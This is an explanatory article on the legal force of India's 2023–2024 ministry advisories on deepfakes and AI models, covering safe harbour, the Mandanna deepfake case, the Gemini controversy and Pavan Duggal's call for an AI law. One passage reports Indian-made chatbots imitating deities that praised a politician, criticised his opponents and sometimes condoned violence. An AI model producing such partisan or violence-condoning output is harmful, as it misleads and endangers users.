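# Pavan Duggal on India's AI advisories of 2023 and 2024

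## Who is Pavan Duggal, and what force does an Indian ministry advisory have?

Between November 2023 and March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms several letters about artificial intelligence, which it calls advisories. Parliament passed no law on the matters they covered. The first advisories dealt with deepfakes, which are images, audio clips or videos made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something that never happened. Later ones covered AI models. On 1 March 2024, the ministry asked companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable models to Indian users. Two weeks later, it replaced that advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement.

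Pavan Duggal, a lawyer who practises before the Supreme Court of India, has argued since 2023 that the country needs a dedicated AI law. His argument is about legislation in general, and no comment by him on the March 2024 advisories has come to light. Judging his argument requires knowing what force an advisory has. An advisory can do nothing directly to a company that ignores it, but it can have indirect effects.

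Duggal joined the Bar in 1988 and runs a technology law firm in New Delhi, Pavan Duggal Associates. He specializes in cyberlaw, the law of the internet and electronic communication, and in recent years has also worked on AI law. Globethics' *Pavan Duggal*, an applied-ethics network's profile of him as a board member, lists him as founder and chairman of the International Commission on Cyber Security Law, president of Cyberlaws.Net, head of the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub and founder of Cyberlaw University, which teaches online. In Udemy's *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, the profile that accompanies his online courses, he claims 203 books, a place among the world's top four cyber lawyers and the position of "foremost authority on AI law". He cites chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok as independent confirmation, but they are poor evidence because they can simply repeat a reputation. NDTV's *Pavan Duggal*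 calls him a Senior Advocate, a rank that Indian courts confer on selected lawyers, while his own profile uses only "Advocate".

### From an Act down to an advisory

Indian law on online platforms comes in layers, and the price of disobedience depends on the layer.

An Act of Parliament ranks above the rest. Only Parliament can pass or amend one, and breaking it can be a crime. The relevant Act here is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on electronic communication and online offences. Under section 66D, a person who uses a computer to cheat by impersonating someone else faces up to three years in prison. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology cited this penalty in *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), a written reply to Parliament on 8 December that year. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social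 media platforms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 officials were considering ending social media companies' blanket protection from liability for their users' posts, which would require consultations and then an amendment to the IT Act.

The government fills in the detail of an Act through rules. Under *Section 87 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, as reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, the central government makes rules by publishing a notification in the Official Gazette, the state's journal of record. It must then lay each rule before each House of Parliament for a total of thirty days while the House is in session. If both Houses agree, they can change or annul the rule, but anything people have already done under it stays valid. The ministry used this power to make the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (the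 IT Rules). A platform that breaks them can lose its protection from liability, as explained below.

Some sections of the IT Act also let an authority issue binding orders. The best known, section 69A, allows the government to block public access to online material on grounds such as security and public order. Vajiram & Ravi's *Section 79 of the IT Act*, a study guide, notes that such an order must be in writing and follow procedural safeguards, and that the Supreme Court upheld the power in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* in 2015. Section 70B lets CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, issue directions on cybersecurity. A company that disobeys these directions commits an offence, and Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, a government guide to the statute, gives the maximum prison term as one year.

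In April 2022 CERT-In directed companies to report cyber incidents and to keep server logs for a rolling 180 days. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation* (2024), a conference page from the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes Duggal as saying that the government had covered every company by "a single stroke of secondary legislation". He thought the directions could be a turning point. So he does not object to the executive acting without a new vote in Parliament, at least when its orders are binding. In the same comments he complained that India had no dedicated cybersecurity law, and he now makes a similar complaint about AI.

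An advisory ranks below all of these. It is a written communication in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. The ministry needs no Gazette notification to send one and does not lay it before Parliament, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals, wrote in 2024 that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, though they show how the government is thinking. The law firm JSA (2024) recorded that both of the ministry's ministers had called the March 2024 advisory non-binding. JSA also read Rule 13 of the IT Rules as letting the ministry issue guidance and advisories to publishers, but considered the ministry's authority to send the March advisory unclear.

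The IT Act's definition of "law" also suggests that advisories are not binding. The definition, which the Income Tax Department's *Information Technology Act, 2000* reproduces, lists instruments ranging from Acts and ordinances to rules, regulations, bye-laws and orders, but not advisories. The omission is not conclusive, because the definition opens with "includes", but it would be odd to leave out a binding instrument that ministries use so often.

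Indian ministries often issue advisories. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported a new one on 2 December 2026, in which the ministry called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected. It does not cover blocking orders under section 69A.

### How a platform keeps its safe harbour, and how it loses it

Platforms read these letters closely because of the safe harbour, their protection under section 79 of the IT Act from liability for what users post. Without it, a person defamed in a video could try to hold the video site responsible as well as the uploader.

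The protection applies to intermediaries. The IT Act defines an intermediary as anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record, or who provides a service with respect to that record. Telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and social networks all count. AI services are harder to classify, because a chatbot composes its answers and does not simply pass on what someone else wrote. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether an AI service qualifies depends on the nature of the service and what it does, as the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). An advisory that threatens to withdraw the safe harbour therefore has little force against an AI developer that never had it.

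Suppose the company is an intermediary. UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*, a copy of section 79 in a UN database, gives the conditions for exemption. Under subsection (1), an intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available. Subsection (2) limits this protection to companies in a fairly passive role. Either the company only provides access to a system that carries other people's information, or it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. The company must also observe "due diligence" and follow any other guidelines that the central government "may prescribe".

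Under subsection (3), a company loses the protection if it conspired in the unlawful act or helped commit it, or if it learns of unlawful material and fails to remove it quickly. According to Business Standard, the trigger for removal in current practice is a government notice or a court order.

The IT Rules set out what "due diligence" requires. Under Rule 3(1)(b), an intermediary must tell users, through its terms of use, privacy policy or user agreement, what they may not post. The list includes obscene and defamatory material, content harmful to children, misinformation, infringement of intellectual property, threats to state security, and impersonation, according to a law firm's analysis, *MEITY Advisory on AI Tools and Intermediaries* (Tripathy, 2024). These categories cover most of what people fear from deepfakes, although the drafters did not have generative AI in mind when they wrote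 the list in 2021. The intermediary must also remind users periodically that it can cut them off for breaking these terms. When Tripathy wrote, once a year was enough. Since February 2026 the minimum has been once every three months, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026).

Under rule 7, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 7 in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*, section 79(1) no longer applies to an intermediary that fails to observe the rules. The intermediary is also liable to punishment under any law in force, including the IT Act and the Indian Penal Code, which was then the country's main criminal code.

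In a hypothetical case, a user posts a deepfake of an actor endorsing a fraudulent investment, and the actor complains to the platform. Under Rule 3(2)(b) as it stood at the end of 2023, the platform has 24 hours from the complaint to remove content that impersonates someone, but it does nothing for a week. The actor sues, and the platform claims the safe harbour in section 79. The actor replies that the platform lost that protection under Rule 7 by breaking Rule 3(2)(b). If the court agrees, the platform loses this defence, but the actor must still show that it committed some wrong under another law. Losing the safe harbour is not itself an offence and carries no fixed fine.

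How much protection a platform loses is less clear. Rule 7 does not expressly limit the loss to the post in dispute. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) takes the broad view that a platform without section 79 protection could be held liable for any content on its systems. On that reading, one mishandled complaint could open the company to claims about millions of unrelated posts. A court might well reject that reading, but a company's lawyers have to plan for it.

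### Why companies still read the letters

The ministry cannot add a new condition to the safe harbour by letter. Section 79 refers to guidelines that the government may "prescribe", and the IT Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. A guideline therefore needs a Gazette notification, and Parliament must have a chance to object.

"Due diligence" is more open to interpretation. A judge usually decides, after the harm, what a careful company would have done. A company that received a letter describing the danger and naming the rule that covers it will struggle to say that it did not know. The ministry presents its advisories as emphasizing duties that already exist, as in the title of a Digital India web page, *Government has issued multiple advisories emphasizing the observance of due diligence obligations*. In its December 2023 reply to Parliament, the ministry likewise described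 its deepfake advisories as drawing attention to provisions of the IT Rules, and warned that platforms that failed in the diligence required there would lose their safe harbour.

Tripathy similarly argues that the revised advisory of March 2024 may not itself be binding, but that a company that disregards it could also breach the diligence duties in the rules, which are enforceable. Other commentators describe advisories as weaker. According to Mondaq's *From Safe Harbour to Command-and-Control*, companies that ignored a ministry direction used to face reputational or political consequences but did not lose their safe harbour. ThePrint says that platforms could contest advisories or delay acting on them without any clearly defined statutory consequence.

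These accounts can be reconciled. A company faces no legal penalty for disregarding the advisory itself, but it can lose the safe harbour for disregarding a duty the advisory describes, and this would be true even if the ministry had never issued it. The advisory changes the company's odds in a later dispute, because it shows how the ministry reads the rule and puts the company on notice. Disregarding it also carries a political risk, since the ministry can amend the rules.

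The ministry has since tried to give its advisories direct legal force. On 30 March 2026 it published a draft Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to comply with any advisory, clarification or guideline that it issued by written order. Compliance would become part of due diligence under section 79, and each such document would have to state its legal basis. The ministry described the draft amendments as "clarificatory and procedural in nature". That description is hard to accept, because the new rule would be almost unnecessary unless it made advisories binding for the first time.

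The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), a research centre in Delhi, objected that the draft exceeds the rule-making power in section 87 and gives advisories the effect of rules without requiring that they be laid before Parliament. The second objection looks right to the extent that Parliament would see Rule 3(4) once but would not formally review the advisories issued under it. The provision was still a proposal in August 2026, when an official said the ministry might notify it separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). No such rule existed when the ministry wrote to platforms in 2023 and 2024.

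### Duties in the rules and duties only in a letter

The legal force of each item in those advisories therefore depends on whether the IT Rules already contained it. The rules already required platforms to act on complaints about impersonation, so a platform that ignored both the advisory and a complaint broke Rule 3(2)(b), and the advisory only weakened its excuse. The permission requirement of 1 March 2024 had no such basis. Tripathy found no provision in the IT Act that empowered the ministry to set up a licensing scheme for AI. A company that launched a model without asking went against the ministry's wishes, but it is hard to name a rule about permission that it broke.

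Many items fall between those two. In 2023 the ministry told platforms that, as part of their "reasonable efforts", they "may also" put in place technology to identify content that breaks the rules. This is the ministry's interpretation of a vague duty. A court could adopt it, or decide that a platform with good complaint handling and no detection software had done enough. Until a court rules, the interpretation is the opinion of an influential but interested party.

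The ministry can also make a request in an advisory compulsory by adding it to the IT Rules. In the revised advisory of 15 March 2024, it asked platforms that allow synthetic media to label it or embed permanent identifying metadata. On 10 February 2026, it notified an amendment to the IT Rules that made labels and traceable metadata compulsory for AI-generated content. The amendment took effect ten days later, and platforms that leave them out now risk losing their protection under section 79.

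## Could the 2023 advisories deal with deepfakes without a new law?

Deepfakes were the problem the ministry had the best chance of handling without a new law, because the IT Rules already required platforms to act on impersonation. Those rules were mostly good enough for getting a video taken down. They were much weaker for finding whoever made it, the difficulty Duggal raised in December 2023, but a good part of that weakness came from how platforms and police used their existing powers.

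### The Mandanna video and the two advisories

On 6 November 2023, a video that seemed to show the film actor Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift went viral in India. Someone had put Mandanna's face on a video of Zara Patel, a social media influencer (Connected to India, 2023). That day, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the ministry's junior minister, posted on X to remind platforms of their duty to remove misinformation.

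The ministry's advisory followed on 7 November, addressed to "significant social media intermediaries", the IT Rules' term for the largest platforms. According to Odisha News Times' *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation*, the ministry asked platforms to make reasonable efforts to identify deepfakes, act on them within the time limits in the rules, stop users from hosting them, and remove any reported deepfake within 36 hours of the report. The ministry also stressed the prison term for cheating by impersonation under section 66D of the IT Act, according to Outlook Business' *Centre Sends Out Advisory To Social Media Intermediaries Over Deepfakes*. A less authoritative account, CAclub's *India issues advisory to social media on deepfakes misinformation*, says the advisory repeated one from six months earlier, which would suggest that the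 first had little effect.

The advisory of 26 December went to all intermediaries and asked for more. The ministry did not release the full text, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023). Its contents are known from press statements and from the Ministry of Electronics and IT's reply to Parliament on 9 February 2024, *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024). Platforms were to tell users at registration and at every login what they may not post. The Week, quoting the advisory, reports that they were also to remind users whenever they uploaded or shared something. Platforms were to warn users about criminal penalties, state in their terms that platforms must report legal violations to the police, offer a simple way to report content inside the app, and refuse advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. They were also to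 "identify and remove" misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. The ministry repeated its warning about safe harbour.

Much of the advisory restated the IT Rules, but the login reminders went beyond them. A platform that gave users only the annual reminder then required complied with that rule without following the advisory. The ministry told Parliament in February that it was "regularly monitoring" compliance with both the advisory and the rules, but gave no figures.

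### 24, 36 or 72 hours

Press reports gave different deadlines for removing a deepfake, and the ministry contributed to the confusion. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that platforms had 36 hours after a report from any user or the government. A month later, in the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Potential Dangers Posed by AI Tools* (2023), he told Parliament that they had 24 hours after a complaint about impersonation. The February reply gives 24 hours in one paragraph and, in another, applies the 36-hour limit to complaints by the impersonated person.

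The text of the rules settles it. These are the limits in the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), as they stood from April 2023:

| What the platform receives | Time limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint from the person shown, or someone acting for them, about nudity, a sexual act or impersonation, including "artificially morphed images" | 24 hours | 3(2)(b) |
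| A court order or government notice about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3(1)(d) |
| A complaint from anyone else asking for removal of most other prohibited content, including misinformation | 72 hours | 3(2)(a) |
| A written order from an authorised agency for information about a user | 72 hours | 3(1)(j) |

So 36 hours was never the limit for an ordinary complaint. It was too long for the person in the video and too short for a stranger who happened to notice it. The mistake could matter in practice, since a platform that removed a deepfake 30 hours after the victim complained would have met the deadline in the minister's post and broken the rule. (In February 2026 the ministry cut the first limit to two hours and the second to three, as Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* explains.)

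### A woman finds a deepfake of herself

Suppose a woman finds a clip on a large social network that shows her face on someone else's body. The body is clothed, and nobody in the clip asks for money. Whoever made it wanted to embarrass her.

She complains to the platform's Grievance Officer. She does not need a lawyer or a court order, or to know who posted the clip. If the clip looks on its face like impersonation, the platform must take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove it within 24 hours. If the platform refuses, it risks losing its safe harbour, and she has 30 days to appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, a three-member panel appointed by the government. The committee must try to decide the appeal within 30 days, which is a long time when a clip is spreading.

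A victim's complaint binds only the service that receives it, so she must complain separately to any other service hosting a copy. The rules also do little to stop someone from uploading the clip again to the same service. Rule 4(4) requires the largest platforms to try to detect exact copies of material they have removed, but only if they removed it after a court order or government notice. This does not include material removed after a victim's complaint, although the same rule separately covers depictions of rape and child sexual abuse.

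Still, this part of the system is reasonably good on paper. It treats a deepfake of her as impersonation, and the platform doesn't have to work out which AI tool someone used to make it.

Punishing the maker is harder, and section 66D, the offence the ministry kept citing, may not apply. It covers only impersonation that amounts to cheating, which in Indian criminal law requires deceiving someone into handing over property, or into doing something that harms, or is likely to harm, the person deceived. A deepfake in which the woman appears to beg her friends for money fits this definition. The clip meant to embarrass her may not, because the people it deceives are its viewers, while the harm falls on her.

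The police seem to have seen the same difficulty in the Mandanna case. According to The News Minute's *Rashmika Mandana's deepfake video*, they registered it under two forgery sections of the Indian Penal Code, one of them for forgery meant to harm a reputation, and under sections 66C and 66E of the IT Act, but not section 66D. The reputation offence is a natural fit. Section 66C punishes dishonest use of another person's password, electronic signature or other "unique identification feature", so a court would have to accept that a face is such a feature. Kashyap (2025), in *The Digital Mirage*, thinks the section does cover deepfakes, but concedes that it predates them. Section 66E is an odd charge because it concerns images of a person's private parts, and the video showed a clothed woman whose body was not Mandanna's.

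The law is clearer for sexually explicit deepfakes. Section 67 punishes publishing obscene material, and Section 67A punishes publishing sexually explicit material with up to five years in prison. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the law was weaker for other deepfakes. In *Deepfake menace* (Hasan, 2023), he asked what happens if a deepfake is not obscene and does only "a small marginal thing".

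The platform could remove the clip without knowing who made it, but whatever the charge, the police cannot prosecute an unknown person. Under the 2021 rules, the woman cannot demand the uploader's details herself, so she has to persuade the police to open a case and send the platform a written order. Even then, the uploader may have copied the clip from somewhere else rather than made it.

### What Duggal said, and when

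Duggal discussed deepfakes in an interview for *Can India tackle deepfakes?* (Krishnan, 2023), which the German broadcaster DW published on 21 December 2023. He said that without a dedicated law on AI, it was a big challenge to identify a deepfake's originator and its first transmitter, who may be different people. According to Duggal, most service providers in India did not want to share information about originators because they feared losing their exemption from liability. He concluded that India should take "more effective action in terms of legal provisions on deep fakes". He also said that the police needed better tools and a new mindset.

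He was blunter with NDTV, saying that people were exploiting loopholes to spread deepfakes and that India needed a new law to regulate AI and make using deepfakes a punishable offence. The interview is undated but seems to be from about December 2023.

Duggal did not discuss the advisories in either interview, so neither statement is a verdict on them. The DW article mentions the November advisory, but his remarks there concern the law in general, and DW published them before the second advisory existed.

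The two interviews contain separate arguments. One is that the law does not properly punish deepfakes, and the other is that investigators cannot find the people responsible. A new offence would help with the first problem but would not by itself help with the second, because the police would still be unable to identify suspects.

### The case that existing law was enough

Chandrasekhar took the opposite view. On 24 November 2023, after meeting the platforms, he said they all agreed that current laws and rules let them "deal with deepfakes conclusively", even while discussion of new ones continued. According to Hasan, Chandrasekhar's senior colleague, the cabinet minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, was saying at about the same time that India needed legislation. When an MP asked on 8 December whether present laws were exhaustive, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology listed existing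 provisions without answering yes or no.

Pranesh Prakash, a law and policy consultant who co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, made a more careful version of the argument in the DW article. He said that deepfake fraud is a problem, but that India already has laws against fraud and impersonation for fraud, and the government should say which gap it wants to fill. Anushka Jain of Digital Futures Lab, a research group, told DW that there was a gap in the law.

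Prakash is right about fraud, since section 66D already covers a scammer who clones a voice to get money out of a relative. His argument applies less easily to deepfakes that humiliate without cheating anyone, where the police had to build a case from forgery and identity theft. Duggal is right that there are loopholes here, though they are narrower than he made them sound. The claim that India had to legislate before the use of deepfakes could be a punishable offence is too strong, because some uses were plainly offences already.

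### Is the missing originator a gap in the law?

Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules requires a large messaging service to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when ordered to by a court or by a competent authority acting under section 69 of the IT Act. The ministry cited the rule to Parliament in February 2024 as one of the tools available.

Rule 4(2) would not help the woman in the example, because it applies only to services used primarily for messaging and she found the clip on a social network. An order under the rule must concern national security, public order or a similar interest, or else rape, sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material. It must also concern an offence "punishable with imprisonment for a term of not less than five years", and section 66D carries at most three. Whether a maximum of exactly five years is enough, as for a first offence under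 section 67A, is arguable. The order identifies the first person to send the material on that service, or the first in India if the material came from abroad. That could be someone who found the deepfake on another site and forwarded it.

The drafters left this legal gap on purpose. They reserved tracing for serious offences and barred it where a less intrusive method would work. Extending it to every deepfake would require messaging services to be able to trace far more of their users' private messages.

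The legal position is much stronger for public posts. A platform must give an authorised agency the information it holds within 72 hours of a written order. When it removes prohibited content, it must preserve the content and associated records for 180 days, and it must keep a user's registration details for 180 days after the account closes. The duty to comply with orders also weakens Duggal's explanation of why companies stay silent. A platform that refuses a valid order breaks a due diligence rule, so withholding the information puts its safe harbour at greater risk than handing it over. Companies might reasonably hesitate over informal requests, since the rules expressly protect a platform that removes content but not one that volunteers a user's identity.

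The Mandanna investigation shows how these duties worked in practice. On 20 December, the day before DW published Duggal's comments, the police said they had traced four suspects, all of them uploaders. NDTV reported that the police had found three of them through data from Meta, which owns Instagram, but that Meta had said it could not provide details of a deleted account. The police also suspected the use of a false identity and a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

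Police arrested Eemani Naveen, a 23-year-old engineer from Andhra Pradesh, on 20 January 2024. He had allegedly made the video to attract followers to his Mandanna fan page, according to Udayavani's *Wanted to increase followers* (2024). To make the arrest, investigators screened about 500 accounts, questioned around 20 people and sent 40 to 50 phones and 10 to 12 laptops for forensic analysis, according to ThePrint's *50 phones, 12 laptops & a deleted email address*. Naveen had deleted the page, the video and the email address he had used to make it, and the software was open source, so no company had customer records to hand over.

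Instagram had made the search harder by quickly removing several copies on its own initiative, as the ministry wanted. The police then struggled to get the records of those accounts. The 180-day rules exist to prevent this. The press reports do not settle whether Meta failed to keep the records, kept them but did not hand them over, or never held what the police asked for. But if the records existed in November 2023, the law already required Meta to keep them. The official summaries of both advisories call for fast removal and do not mention preservation. This was a missed opportunity, because an advisory is a good way to remind companies of a neglected duty.

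The case is therefore better evidence of poor enforcement than of a missing law. The police found their suspect without a new statute, but they needed more than two months and a forensic effort that few victims other than film stars could expect. Kashyap, who favours a dedicated Synthetic Media Regulation Act, also finds low conviction rates and slow resolution in official complaint data, and both problems would remain under a new Act.

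The ministry itself reopened the matter on 20 November 2024, when it set up a committee on deepfakes, one day before a hearing at the Delhi High Court on two petitions about them. The court told the committee to study foreign law and hear from victims and platforms in *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024). In its status report for that case, the ministry disclosed that its own deepfake detection software was still being tested, eleven months after it had told platforms to identify and remove deepfakes.

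The February 2026 amendment, which also introduced compulsory labels, bears directly on the woman's problem. A user who breaks the rules may now have their identity disclosed to the victim, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* (2026). The ministry made this change without the AI law Duggal had called for. Disclosure must follow applicable law, but the clause does not clearly require a court order, and Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute asked Outlook India whether a politician could use it to identify a satirist.

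## Could the ministry require permission for untested AI models, and why did it drop the requirement?

The ministry could ask companies to seek permission before releasing an AI model, but it could not require them to because no rule gave it that power. It dropped the request after two weeks of criticism.

### Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024 the journalist Arnab Ray posted screenshots of Google's chatbot Gemini answering the question "Is Modi a fascist?" Gemini replied that the Prime Minister had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Mukherji reports in *Google AI's answer on whether Modi is 'fascist' sparks outrage in India* that it gave no similar answer about Donald Trump or Volodymyr Zelensky. Modi's supporters accused Gemini of bias.

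Chandrasekhar said the answer violated the IT Rules and criminal law. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on politics and current events. Chandrasekhar responded on 24 February that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law", according to Telangana Today's *'Digital Nagriks' not to be experimented with 'unreliable' AI models* (a *nagrik* is a citizen). The government had told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI, and The Wire (2024) saw the row over Gemini as a complete change of mood.

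The accusation against Google was weak. Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules requires only "reasonable efforts" against prohibited content, and The Wire found it hard to explain how Gemini had broken it. Gemini had reported other people's opinions, so proving its sentence false would have required proving that no expert held them. In Chandrasekhar's favour, the full rule, which the compliance firm Lexplosion quotes in *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, covers the intermediary's own efforts as well as its efforts to restrain users, so Google could not simply answer that no user had written the sentence.

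He had already complained about Google in November 2023, when its earlier chatbot, Bard, described the pro-government website OpIndia as biased and unreliable. He said then that bias in AI platforms violated the rules. Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* describes that episode and also reports that Indian-made chatbots imitating Hindu deities had praised Modi, criticised his opponents and sometimes condoned violence. By his standard, those chatbots also violated the rules.

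The Gemini row probably prompted the advisory of 1 March, but the only evidence is the timing and wording. Chandrasekhar objected to "unreliable" models and algorithms, and the ministry used the same words six days later. The advisory may also have had other causes. A general election was weeks away, and the ministry was already discussing AI provisions for a planned Digital India Act. In January it had raised the possibility of amending Rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models if the Act took too long, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024).

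### What the ministry asked for on 1 March

The advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is barely two pages long. The ministry addressed it to all "intermediaries / platforms", presented it as a continuation of its December advisory, and said that companies were failing in their due diligence.

The advisory's first instruction was that companies "ensure" that AI tools on their services did not let users post or share anything prohibited by Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act. This is stricter than the existing law it appears to restate, which requires reasonable efforts, because a company can make those efforts and still fail to ensure the result.

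The advisory also told companies to make sure their systems did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process". The ministry did not say what counted as bias, and AZB & Partners could not find bias or electoral integrity in the rule's list of prohibited content. Tripathy doubts that anyone could comply fully. Most Indian languages give nouns a gender, so a test for bias has to work differently from one designed for English, and some biases appear only when people use a model in a particular setting.

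Under the permission requirement, a company needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before it used "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms and made them available to users on the "Indian Internet". The ministry did not say which office to apply to, what an application should contain, how long a decision would take or whether a company could appeal. It also did not define "unreliable", a serious omission because every chatbot makes mistakes. As Tripathy points out, India had no testing standard, certification or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show its model was reliable. Read literally, the clause also covered Gemini, which was already on the market.

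Besides getting permission, the company had to label the model's output as possibly wrong, and it could use a "consent popup" to tell users so. It also had to explain in its terms of service what would happen to people who dealt in unlawful content, from account suspension to legal punishment. The rules already required most of this explanation.

The ministry also wanted synthetic text, audio and video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake to carry a label or permanent metadata showing that it was synthetic, or identifying the service, the user or the first originator. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan connects this to the tracing rule for large messaging services and notes that the advisory applied to intermediaries and platforms in general. The advisory therefore asked for a form of identification that the rules required only from the largest services. AZB & Partners warn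 that people can easily remove AI watermarks at the point of origin, which made the method unreliable.

The ministry asked for compliance "with immediate effect" and a status report within 15 days. It warned of prosecution for breaches of the IT Act and the IT Rules, but not for breaches of the advisory itself.

### An "insurance policy"

Start-ups objected at once. In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024), Amber Sinha, a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, quotes one complaint that the advisory "kills startups" and favours giant corporations that can afford the extra testing and approval.

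On 4 March Chandrasekhar answered on X that only "large platforms" needed permission and that the requirement "will not apply to startups". According to ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms*, he called asking for permission, labelling and telling users about untested platforms an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, said that the advisory was aimed at social media platforms and did not apply to platforms in healthcare or agriculture. The Wire reported that he also described it as advice to "test your model before launching", not a "regulatory framework".

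The insurance argument does not work. Sinha asks what law lets the government give extra protection to a platform that is otherwise breaking the law, and why start-ups should have to go without it. The first question is the stronger objection, because Section 79 of the IT Act does not offer immunity in return for ministry approval. A person defamed by a chatbot could sue even if an official had approved the launch. At most, permission would have helped the company argue that it had been careful.

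Vaishnaw described the advisory as advice to test a model before launch, which would leave the decision with the company. That description is easier to defend, but the ministry had written a permission requirement, which gives the decision to the government.

### What changed on 15 March

The revised advisory removed the two items that companies disliked most and kept nearly everything else. The ministry issued it a day before the status reports were due.

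| Item | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Needed for under-tested or unreliable models | Dropped |
| Status report | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Warning about unreliable output | Label, with an optional consent pop-up | Kept, with "or equivalent mechanism" added |
| Bias and elections | Systems must not permit bias or threaten elections | Kept |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Widened to other laws in force |
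| Synthetic content | Label or metadata showing its origin | Widened to identify whoever later alters it |
| Companies addressed | All intermediaries and platforms | Unchanged |

The new reference to other laws made little difference. Rule 3(1)(b) already prohibited content that "violates any law for the time being in force", so the 1 March advisory covered other laws too. AZB & Partners and JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* both list the reference as an expansion, though Lexplosion's summary leaves it out.

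The original advisory already covered all platforms. JSA also says that the ministry extended it from significant platforms to all of them, but that is true only by comparison with what the ministers had said on 4 March. The ministry could have written the start-up exemption into the revised advisory but did not.

The change to metadata was more substantial, since a service would now have to record who altered synthetic content as well as where it came from. Tripathy expected tagging to be slow and expensive, and the ministry had not said which kinds of label it would accept.

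### Two companies launch a chatbot

Suppose two companies each want to release a test version of a chatbot. One is a social network with 20 million registered users in India, and the other is a start-up with a dozen employees and no other product.

If the social network launches on 10 March, the ministry expects it to have permission. The network has well over five million registered users, which makes it a "significant social media intermediary", so the ministers' statements do not exempt it. It can write to the ministry's cyber law group, which sent the advisory, but the group has no deadline for replying. It can also launch without an answer. The IT Act has no penalty for that, but the company would be defying the ministry that writes its rules, and six days later it would have to send that ministry a compliance report.

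On 10 March, the advisory covers the start-up if it is an intermediary or a platform, but a minister has said on X that start-ups do not need permission. The post cannot amend an official document, and neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines "start-up". Still, the ministry would look foolish if it pursued a company for relying on the minister's post, so the start-up can reasonably launch without asking.

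On 20 March the social network no longer needs permission or has to submit a report. It should still warn users that the chatbot may be wrong and label synthetic output that could mislead people. The start-up doesn't need permission either, but it is less clearly exempt from the other duties than it was ten days earlier, because Chandrasekhar's statement concerned the old advisory and the new one is addressed to all intermediaries and platforms. The start-up may never receive the new advisory, though. According to Mondaq, the ministry reportedly sent it to eight of the largest services, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and ShareChat.

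### Is a chatbot developer an intermediary?

The ministry presented both advisories as guidance on due diligence, which is a duty of intermediaries, but a model's developer may not be an intermediary.

Chandrasekhar treated Google as an intermediary when he accused Gemini of breaking the IT Rules, and Tripathy also classes ChatGPT as one. The argument is that a chatbot fits the Act's broad definition because it receives a user's prompt, stores it and provides a service with respect to it. But the chatbot also writes the answer itself, which makes the classification difficult. *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper by Mohanty and Sahu (2024) for the think tank Carnegie India, reports that an Indian lawyer said the Act's existing definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI.

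A chatbot's answers are not third-party information, so safe harbour probably does not cover them, even if the developer counts as an intermediary. The threat to withdraw safe harbour is much stronger against a social network, which needs that protection for millions of users' posts. Google is in both positions because it develops Gemini and owns YouTube.

The ministry tried to cover everyone by writing "intermediaries / platforms", but the law does not define "platform". A shop that sells its own stock online is commonly called a platform, though it is not legally an intermediary. Tripathy thinks applying the advisories to such companies would have been overreach. The advisories were more likely to affect model developers indirectly, through contracts. An intermediary that used someone else's model would demand warranties, audits and a promise to cover its losses, which would pass the duties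 on to the developer.

### Power, vagueness and free speech

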